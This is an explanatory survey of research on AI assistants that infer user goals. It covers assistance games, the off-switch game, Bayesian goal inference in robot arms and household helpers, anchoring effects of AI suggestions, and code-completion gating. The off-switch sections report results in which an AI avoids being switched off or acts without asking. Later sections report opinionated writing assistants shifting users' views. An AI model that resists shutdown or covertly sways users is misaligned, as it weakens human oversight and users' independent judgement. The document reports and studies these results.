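Most researchers had tested assistance games on small problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant can move around, place blocks, break them or do nothing. Each correct change earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1 point. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

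PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this game. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It was idle rather than waiting, because it still built almost nothing no matter how much the human's building revealed about what they wanted.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves. Working alone, a simulated human took an average of 245 actions to build about 90% of a house. With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 179 actions, and slightly more of the house was completed. The assistant built about 26% of the house.

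Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others. One predicted the human's next actions, as code completion does, and acted only when it was confident. The other started from the same model and was trained further to imitate an expert human helper. Each saved the simulated human only four or five actions. Holding back when unsure was evidently not enough to make the first one useful, since it built only about 2% of the house.

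Sixteen people then each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human player 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's more helpful actions came after mistakes. For example, when it built walls too tall and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. The study did not test versions of AssistanceZero that waited more or less than the original, so it shows that a helper trained in an assistance game can be useful, but not how much of the benefit came from waiting.

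The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated human they were trained with. The worst assistants were trained with two models based on the assumption that people build almost optimally. Those models had finished about 80% of a house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players and had built 26% of the house by then. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 building sessions by five people to train this model, which is encouraging for repeating the method elsewhere, although placing blocks from a visible blueprint is more orderly than most work.

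### The off-switch game

The robot can also propose an action and let the human decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a model of this kind to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent that, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

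- It can act immediately, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it intends to do and waiting for a response. The human then either permits the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points, as in the programmer example. A faultless human permits the action only when it is worth 10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the other two options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot believes that the action could be good or bad.

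If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, they allow a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5 points. This value falls by one point for every further 10 percentage points of error, so deferring is worth 2 points at an error rate of 40%, the same as acting, and 1 point if the human decides by tossing a coin.

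When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in this example, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would need a human who errs less than 5% of the time. But if the human's only mistake is to allow bad actions, deferring is still at least as good as acting. Deferring is worse only when the human stops too many good actions, which in the original example means more than two-thirds of them.

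Deferring in this game is closer to asking than to waiting. In the programmer example, the editor showed nothing while it waited, and the programmer's next line could indicate either goal. Here the human has to consider a proposal and can only permit or stop it. Stopping it shows that the action was bad but not what would have been better, so even a faultless human raises the value only to 6, not 10. The game also leaves out the effort of considering the proposal. If that effort reduced the value by 4 points, as the question did in the programmer example, deferring to a faultless human would be worth no more than acting.

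### Human error and private information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. For adults, they use a noisy-choice model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In this model, someone who errs 10% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 45% of the time when 1 point is at stake. A robot that is 60% sure of its action should therefore defer on the large decision but act on the small one.

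It is hard to choose how uncertain a robot should be about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very sure what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. A very uncertain robot has a strong reason to defer, but may do so too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's response as a message and finds that the human has no incentive to lie.

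People may also be unsure what they want. A new subscriber to a music service might play jazz on Monday and folk on Tuesday to find out which they like. An assistant that treated each choice as a settled preference would misjudge their taste. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies such repeated choices using simulated people who learn from experience. When the assistant had the correct model of how the person learned, it improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. When it assumed that the person already knew their preferences and made only random mistakes, results could be worse than with no assistance.

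A perfectly rational human can still lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models such a human and an AI that wants the same outcome, each with private information. It finds that the best joint plan sometimes has the AI avoid being switched off.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An assistant knows whether it is about to send draft A or draft B, and the user knows whether client 1 or client 2 is waiting. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can ask "Send?" but cannot say which draft it has. The drafts have these values:

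| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 10 | −2 |
| Draft B | −10 | 10 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which draft is involved. Their best response is to refuse for client 1 and agree for client 2, which averages 2 points. A better plan is to send draft A without asking and ask only about draft B. The user then knows that a question means draft B, and agrees only for client 2. This plan averages 4.5 points, even though the assistant sometimes sends a draft that a fully informed user would have stopped. If the assistant could name the draft, it should always ask, and the average would rise to 5.

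Better communication restores deference in this example, but not in every case. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, letting the human and the AI communicate more never lowers the payoff of the best plan, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel.

### People who act in order to teach

In an assistance game, the human may do slightly worse work now because doing so gives the robot more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items of any kind. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

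Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 points and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human working efficiently alone would make two staples. The robot would infer a clear preference from this and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the human makes one of each, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The human gives up 0.02 points at the start and the pair gains 4.1 later. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a human working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

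A robot that expects efficient work can misread or miss such signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block at the side. Anyone building the low shape would do that, but so would half of the people building the tall one if they choose at random between the two equally good moves, so the action favours the low shape by only two to one.

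If the robot started with a 20% belief in the low shape, its belief rises to a third after the human's first move. It still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top, which is wrong if the human wanted the low shape. If the human had placed the first block on top instead, the robot would have put its own block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So although the robot let the human go first, no first move could have corrected it.

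The problem disappears if both players reason about each other. People who want the tall shape lose nothing by starting on top, so a side move can signal the low shape. A robot that expects this convention can identify the goal from a single move, whatever its starting belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works whenever each goal has a distinct set of best signals and the human loses nothing by using them. They checked the result by computation, not with human participants.

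The convention can make the robot fail more often if the human isn't teaching. With the same 20% starting belief, suppose that people who want the tall shape still choose their first move at random. Half of them, or 40% of all people, start at the side, and the robot builds the wrong shape for them. The robot that expected only efficient work would fail only the 20% who want the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this concern, and reply that their robot at least gives people more control over the outcome. That is true for people who know the convention, but a newcomer would have to discover it first.

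## Inferring a goal from what the user does

An assistant can learn what people want from actions such as steering a robot arm or typing a line of code, even though most of them aren't trying to teach it anything. It can do this if it can predict how someone with each possible goal would behave. The standard prediction is that people tend to choose more efficient ways of reaching their goal, but not always the most efficient one.

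### From costs to probabilities

Cost here means anything the person would rather avoid, such as time, effort or distance. The usual formula is:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × Q(s, a, g)) / sum over a′ of exp(−β × Q(s, a′, g))

- s is the current situation, a is the action the person takes, and g is a goal they might have.
- Q(s, a, g) is the expected total cost of reaching g if the person starts with a.
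- exp(x) is e to the power of x, where e is about 2.72.
- a′ stands for each available action in turn. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to one.
- β (beta) sets how closely people's choices follow the costs.

The probability of an action falls exponentially as its cost rises, at a rate set by β. If β is 1, an action that costs one unit more than another is about 37% as likely, and one that costs two units more is about 14% as likely. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if β is very high, they almost always take the lowest-cost action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar assumption in the off-switch game, where people erred mostly when little was at stake.

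*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses a version of this model for a robot arm that a person steers towards one of several objects. The cost of a sequence of inputs is the sum of the costs of its steps, and engineers can learn those costs from recordings of people doing the task. Dividing by the sum over all possible sequences is hard because there are too many to list, so Javdani and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, calculating one combined cost for all the ways of continuing from each position.

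These predictions supply the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. Researchers call this method *inverse planning* because a planner normally starts with the goal and works out the actions.

### Two cups

Suppose a robot arm faces two cups and the person steering it is equally likely to want either. Someone who wants the cup on the right pushes the joystick right with probability 0.8 and left otherwise. Someone who wants the cup on the left pushes right with probability 0.3, perhaps to steer around a jug, and left otherwise. If β is 1, these probabilities imply that the cost of pushing right is 1.39 units lower than the cost of pushing left for the first person and 0.85 units higher for the second.

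Each rightward push multiplies the odds on the right-hand cup by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The robot's probability for that cup rises from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. If the robot reaches for a cup only once its probability is at least 0.9, it waits for the third push. Under Horvitz's formula, a threshold of 0.9 is appropriate when reaching for the wrong cup does nine times as much harm as reaching for the correct one does good.

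A leftward push is stronger evidence than a rightward one in this example, because it divides the odds on the right cup by 3.5. If the person pushes right twice and then left, the robot's belief that the person wants the right cup drops to 0.67, and it takes two more rightward pushes to raise that belief above 0.9.

How long the robot waits also depends on β, which sets how closely it expects people to follow the costs. If the costs stay the same but the robot assumes a β of 2, its belief passes 0.9 after two pushes and reaches 0.97, when the correct figure for this person is 0.88. With a β of 0.5, it would wait for five pushes. If an engineer overestimates how carefully people steer, the robot will therefore act too soon.

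An assistant can treat β as another unknown instead of choosing a single value. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes an assistant called CLIPS that starts with a range of possible values for β and updates its belief about β along with its belief about the goal. If someone makes several moves that suit no goal well, CLIPS can conclude that they are careless and give less weight to each move.

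### When a helper counts its own moves

Suppose that the person pushes right once, which gives a belief of 0.73, and the robot starts drifting towards the right cup. If the robot treats its own movement as if the person had steered it, two movements have the same effect as two more pushes:

| Event | Belief from the person's pushes | Belief if the robot's moves also count |
|---|---|---|
| The person pushes right | 0.73 | 0.73 |
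| The robot moves right | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| The robot moves right again | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The robot's belief rises to 0.95, past its threshold of 0.9, without any new evidence. That belief implies a 5% chance of being wrong, but the real chance is 27%. Even if the robot started with a belief of only 0.51 in the right cup and the person did nothing, three of the robot's own movements would also raise that belief to 0.95.

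To save computation, an engineer might have a robot infer the user's goal by comparing only the arm's starting and current positions, ignoring the user's inputs in between. Javdani and colleagues point out that many earlier systems did this. The shortcut works if the person alone moved the arm. If the robot has been helping, the arm's position partly reflects the robot's own prediction, which creates positive feedback that raises its confidence in whatever goal it already rated likely.

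Their remedy is to multiply together only the probabilities of the person's inputs, each calculated from the position the arm was in at the time. In one of their demonstrations, the arm moved by itself to a position that suited several objects, and its beliefs stayed exactly as they were. When the person pushed forward, objects in that direction became more likely. (The robot chose its movements by hindsight optimisation, which plans as if the goal were about to become known.)

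Javdani and colleagues' remedy still assumes that the person steers as if the robot were not helping. A person who sees the robot's arm already heading for the right cup may stop steering or steer only to correct it, and the model does not predict either change.

CLIPS deals with the same problem using ideas from the study of causation. It assumes that the person has a joint plan covering both their own moves and the assistant's. An outside observer could learn about the plan from both partners' moves, but the assistant can learn only from the person's, because it chose its own based on its guess about the goal. CLIPS therefore marks the assistant's moves with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for something that is set instead of observed. In the calculation, the probability of the person's action replaces the probability of both partners' actions. The calculation still accounts for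 the effects of the assistant's moves. If the assistant has opened a door, CLIPS evaluates the person's next step given that the door is open.

The assistant also shouldn't count its own inaction as evidence of the person's goal, which is especially important if it often waits. Suppose the person might want either a gem behind a locked door, which the assistant should open, or a gem they can reach alone. The joint plan has the assistant standing still on 20% of turns if the person wants the locked gem and 90% if they want the other. If the assistant starts undecided, stands still for three turns and counts this as evidence, it becomes 99% sure that the person doesn't need help. It then keeps standing still, even though it first did so only because it didn't know the goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following* warns of this error but gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

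A user's actions may reveal little about their goal, even when the assistant's calculations are correct. The study tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four gems, in which a person took some steps and then gave an instruction that was often ambiguous. Using the steps alone, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.31, little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. Using the instruction alone, it gave 0.55, and using both, 0.74. The study used puzzles chosen so that context mattered, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere, but the result suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely only on watching when the user has also said something.

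### NOPA, a helper that watches first

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household helper that stands still until it has inferred the user's goal with confidence. They tested it in a simulated home, where the user, either a person or a program simulating one, set a table, loaded a dishwasher, stocked a fridge, prepared a meal or fetched snacks. These five kinds of task covered 661 possible goals, which differed in the objects needed, how many of each, and where to put them.

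NOPA uses a neural network to compare the current state of the home with its state at the start and propose 20 goals. A planner then predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal. If the person does something that isn't in the plan for a goal, NOPA discards that goal. It proposes new goals once it has discarded all 20 or the 15 steps have passed.

Finally, NOPA looks for a useful step towards the remaining goals. A step's value depends on the probability that the person needs it multiplied by the time it would save, minus the helper's effort and any mess. If NOPA has inferred which plates the person wants but not which table they are for, it can hand over the plates instead of guessing the table. It also puts back objects the person turns out not to need.

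In one episode, the person was setting a kitchen table for three. By the second step they had started walking towards the dishwasher, so NOPA discarded goals involving apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. At step 8 the person picked up a fork, and NOPA inferred that they were setting a table for at least one. It first acted on the next step, when it went to fetch a plate. It inferred which table to use only at step 10, when the person walked towards the one in the kitchen.

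Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with several simpler helpers in 100 episodes, set in two apartments that had not appeared in training:

- One helper always acted on the single goal that the neural network thought most likely.
- Another used NOPA's inferences but took whichever first action appeared in the most plans.
- A third ignored the person's behaviour and looked for steps that would suit as many randomly chosen goals as possible.
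- A fourth picked one goal at random and stuck to it.

Speed-up is the number of steps the person needs alone, divided by the number needed with the helper, minus one. A speed-up of 1 means the task takes half as many steps. A helper that already knew the goal achieved 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. NOPA had the largest speed-up of the helpers that didn't know the goal. Its advantage over the helper that committed to a single goal was greater when the neural network guessed less accurately because it had learned from 300 examples instead of 6,000. Removing the check against the person's actions made NOPA significantly less useful.

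These comparisons support keeping several goals in mind and testing them against behaviour. They don't show how much standing still helps by itself, because the confidence NOPA needed before moving was never varied. Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials in which ten people worked either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again performed best, and its speed-up with people did not differ significantly from its speed-up with the simulated person, though such a small sample could easily miss a difference.

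NOPA's own actions can still affect its guesses about the person's goal. Its neural network processes every change in the home, including those NOPA made, so a plate that NOPA put on the table might make a table-setting goal seem more likely. The later check limits this effect because it uses only the person's actions.

### What a pause can show

Javdani and colleagues treat the absence of input as no evidence of the user's goal. That is correct if a pause, like the programmer's blank line, is equally likely under every goal. But if reaching the left cup means planning a route around a jug, people who want that cup may pause more often at the start. A pause would then be slight evidence that the user wants the left cup.

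A pause more often indicates whether a person wants help than which goal they have. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used reading time this way. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared AI help that people requested by pressing a button during puzzles with help triggered by a timer. People had been idle for an average of 4.7 seconds when they pressed the button and 7.3 seconds when the timer triggered help. People who wanted help therefore tended to ask before the timer would have offered it.

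The idle times before a button press varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, so no single cutoff would suit everyone. A shorter timer would also interrupt people who were thinking productively. Pauses are just as ambiguous in a code editor, where a programmer who stops typing may be planning the next line or checking the last one.

Silence after the assistant has acted is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot estimates a 0.73 probability that the user wants the right-hand cup and moves towards it. Everyone who wants that cup lets the robot continue, but so do 40% of those who want the left-hand cup. Silence then raises the probability to 0.87. If correcting the robot takes more effort, so that 80% of those who want the left-hand cup let it continue, silence raises the probability only to 0.77.

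The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An assistant that is hard to correct will therefore learn less when a user doesn't object.

### When help changes the next action

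An assistant that ignores its own moves when inferring a goal can still become overconfident, because those moves can change what the person does. Suppose a robot leans towards the right cup, and people who want the left cup now push right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, because some go along with the robot and others are slow to react. People who want the right cup push right with probability 0.9. Three rightward pushes should then raise the robot's belief that the person wants the right cup from 0.50 to only 0.77. A robot that still used the old probabilities would reach 0.95, even though it had counted only the person's pushes.

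In principle, the assistant can replace P(action | goal) with P(action | goal, what the assistant has just done), but someone would have to measure how people with known goals respond to each kind of help. The assistant could also wait until it has seen at least one action that it hasn't influenced. The benefit of waiting depends on how strongly early suggestions sway people. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in medical judgement and in writing.

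### Who judges first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Horvitz and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise their diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who made their own judgment before seeing it. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, which made agreement easy. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the first group accepted it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

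The flag's influence is clearest near the cutoff. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, although X-rays just above and just below that level should look very similar. Among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment first, the share identifying a finding jumped from 20% just below the cutoff to 48% just above it. Among those who made their own diagnosis first, it rose from 25% to 40%. Most of that smaller rise must reflect the X-rays themselves, because these radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's assessment.

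A judgement someone makes before seeing any suggestion is therefore better evidence of what they think than one they make afterwards. But the radiologists who judged first benefited little from the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. They kept their original diagnosis in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

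Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI first and 90% for those who did not. On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI first also raised acceptance of the AI's flags less for conditions that needed urgent care, from 65% to 67%, than for less serious findings, from 65% to 76%.

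*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found a clearer advantage in bringing in the AI later. Specialists counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings with AI help either from the start or as a check on work they had already done. The later check reduced their tendency to undercount by about 24 percentage points. Many still preferred to have the AI from the start because the work felt faster and they were more confident.

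Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the influence of an AI's estimate more directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. If the expert had said 40% and the AI said 60%, the final answer would tend to fall near the middle. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

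The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side in agreement with it. In 29 assessments, the AI corrected an expert's mistake.

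The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The experts looked at every image again in the second round. Even without the AI's answer, a second look would bring many estimates closer to the truth, and so closer to those of a reasonably accurate AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the shift came from the second look, but the study had none.

Outside medicine, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) found a strong effect of order in an experiment whose analysis plan they had published in advance. They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary and a set of customer reviews in either order. The AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. Customer reviews had about the same influence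 in either position.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, people were poor judges of what influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%. Asking users whether a suggestion influenced them is therefore an unreliable way to correct for its influence. The researchers edited the summaries to be entirely positive or negative, and nobody was spending real money, so the effect may be smaller in a real shop.

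### Suggestions that change what people write

If an assistant changes a writer's opinion, it can't recover the original by watching the writer for longer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether automatic writing suggestions change people's opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, one used an assistant instructed to argue that social media is good, and one used an assistant instructed to argue that it is bad. Both assistants were based on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

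The assistant requested a suggestion from the model whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, and the text appeared about 1.5 seconds after the pause began. Some writers were therefore probably still deciding what to say when the assistant's opinion appeared.

Compared with the unaided group, writers whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers whose assistant criticised it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, so some of it came from accepting text for convenience. But it was still clear among people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

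In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own views, only 30% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument. The researchers had deliberately made the model strongly one-sided, so the experiment shows that suggestions can influence opinions, but not how much ordinary writing tools normally do so.

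Later work found the same effect on more contentious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

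*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how people can end up with an assistant's opinion without accepting any idea they dislike. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas to offer. They then rewrote the suggestions in their own tone and added their own experiences, which made the assistant's framing harder to separate from theirs. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it gives a good reason to treat an accepted suggestion as something the writer is willing to use, rather than as what they would have written.

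People who read AI-assisted text misjudge the writer, and an assistant that learns from the text makes the same kind of mistake. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read them without knowing which were which. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and privileged. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions after learning about them, so their choice of text was poor evidence of how they wanted to come across.

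### Habits, slips and changes of mind

An assistant can also misread actions that it did not influence. The noisy-choice formula treats each mistake as a separate accident, but a habit produces the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that half of the people steering the robot always begin with three pushes to the right, whichever cup they want, because of how they hold the joystick. The other half behave as in the original example. Three rightward pushes then justify a belief of only 0.60 in the right cup, not 0.95, because they are mostly evidence of the habit. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.94 wouldn't help, since the robot would still calculate a belief of 0.95 after the third push.

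Lowering β for everyone allows for habits, but it also makes the robot slower to infer the goals of people who steer deliberately. Learning each person's habits works better, though it takes repeated observation, preferably of tasks whose goal becomes clear at the end. If someone has pushed right at the start of every task this month, that push is weak evidence of their goal, and the robot should look at what they do next.

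An assistant can handle a user's slips more easily if it never rules a goal out completely. Under the noisy-choice formula, one push in the wrong direction makes a goal less likely, but later pushes can raise its probability again. NOPA discards a goal as soon as the person does something outside its predicted plan, so one absent-minded detour can eliminate the correct goal. It reduces this risk by proposing new goals when none are left, but the correct goal can stay off the list until then.

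The calculation for the two cups also assumes that the person wants the same cup throughout. Suppose that after three rightward pushes they change their mind and begin pushing left. The probability the robot assigns to the right cup falls from 0.95 to 0.84 after one leftward push and to 0.61 after two. The robot doesn't favour the left cup until the third leftward push.

The robot can respond faster to a change of mind if it allows for one. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance, before each new push, that the person has switched to the other cup. Its belief after three rightward pushes is then 0.90 instead of 0.95, just enough to act, and two leftward pushes lower it to 0.26. If the robot assumed more frequent changes, it would notice a switch even sooner, but three pushes would no longer raise its belief past the threshold. It would then have to wait longer before helping anyone whose goal stayed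 the same.

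## Code completion: withholding suggestions the user would reject

Programmers reject many more AI code completion suggestions than they accept, and the editor can log each decision. Engineers use these logs to build *display gates*, rules or models that determine whether the editor shows a suggestion. Most gates estimate how likely the programmer is to accept it. This estimate helps the editor avoid interruptions, but it is only indirect evidence of what the programmer wants to write.

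### What the logs contain

*Telemetry* is the record of events that a program sends back to its developer. Copilot's telemetry includes when each suggestion appeared, the code it was based on, the suggested text and whether the programmer accepted it. Continuing to type counts as a rejection. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) analysed two weeks of telemetry from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft who were writing Python. The users accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions they were shown, an *acceptance rate* of 19.9% (the paper gives 21.4%). These figures are for the 2022 version of Copilot and are now out of date, but later gates follow much the same design.

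The logs don't record what happens between events. A programmer who rejects a suggestion after 20 seconds may have spent that time checking it, reading documentation or talking to a colleague. Telemetry doesn't show why people ignored an offer, but researchers can ask them in user studies of proactive programming assistants.

Unwanted suggestions also waste computing power. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report that only 31% of completion requests in JetBrains code editors led to a suggestion on the screen, and that programmers accepted 31% of those. About nine in ten requests therefore added nothing to the code. Companies have a financial reason to build gates even if users don't mind seeing unwanted suggestions.

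In the studies below, acceptance rates range from about 1% to over 30%, partly because some tools offer help much more often than others and partly because the definition of a rejection differs between tools. A change in one tool's rate is therefore more informative than a comparison between two tools.

### When showing a suggestion saves time

Mozannar and colleagues judge a suggestion by whether it shortens the time a programmer needs to finish a piece of code. Their calculation uses five quantities:

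- p is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion.
- V is the time they spend verifying it, whether or not they accept it.
- L is the latency, the time they spend waiting for it to appear. If they keep working and aren't expecting a suggestion, L is zero.
- E is the time they spend editing it after accepting it.
- W is the time they would need to write the code themselves.

If a programmer who rejects a suggestion has gained nothing from reading it, they still need the full time W afterwards. The expected times are then:

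time if shown = V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

time if hidden = W

Showing the suggestion saves time only if the first is smaller than the second. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (V + L) / (W − E)

This threshold is the sum of verification time and latency, divided by the difference between the writing time after a rejection and the editing time after an acceptance. It is Horvitz's threshold with harm and benefit measured in seconds.

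Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer would need 20 seconds to write a short function, 3 seconds to check a suggested version and 5 seconds to edit it. If they don't have to wait for the suggestion, the threshold is 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. If they wait 1.5 seconds for it, the threshold rises to (3 + 1.5) / (20 − 5), or 30%.

The formula assumes that accepting a suggestion and editing it is quicker than rejecting it and writing the code. It also assumes that people either accept or reject, which is nearly true, because users browsed through alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions. The assumption that a rejected suggestion is useless is less accurate, because a programmer might reject a function but notice in it the name of a library they had forgotten. If that cuts their writing time from 20 seconds to 18, the appendix's fuller version of the formula gives a threshold of about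 8% instead of 20%.

The formula also accounts for the value of waiting, because Mozannar and colleagues define the writing time W to include any help from later suggestions. If the editor could make a much better suggestion after one more line, W might be 12 seconds instead of 20, and the threshold for showing something now would rise from 20% to 43%. The editor should therefore interrupt less readily when waiting is likely to improve its suggestions.

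In practice, nobody could calculate this from the telemetry. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in verification time, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They could predict acceptance much better, so their gate compares the predicted probability of acceptance with fixed cutoffs. This leaves out the part of the formula that accounts for the chance that a better suggestion may be one line away.

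### Hiding suggestions in two stages

The gate runs at each pause in typing. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, a preliminary model uses the code so far and the session's recent history to estimate the chance that the programmer will accept it. If the programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, they will probably reject the next one too, so the gate can skip generating it to save computation. If the preliminary model's estimate is inconclusive, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a fuller model decides whether to show it. This model also uses the suggestion's text, its length and Copilot's confidence in it.

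The suggestion itself provides much of the information useful for predicting whether the user will accept it. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, the fuller model scores the accepted one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the preliminary model and 50% for guessing. Deciding before generating the suggestion therefore saves computing power but is less accurate.

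Engineers set the gate's caution by choosing what share of the suggestions it hides should be ones programmers would have rejected anyway. Mozannar and colleagues tested several settings on logged suggestions not used in training. One setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of all the suggestions. If the system generated every suggestion before the gate was applied, the gate could hide 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

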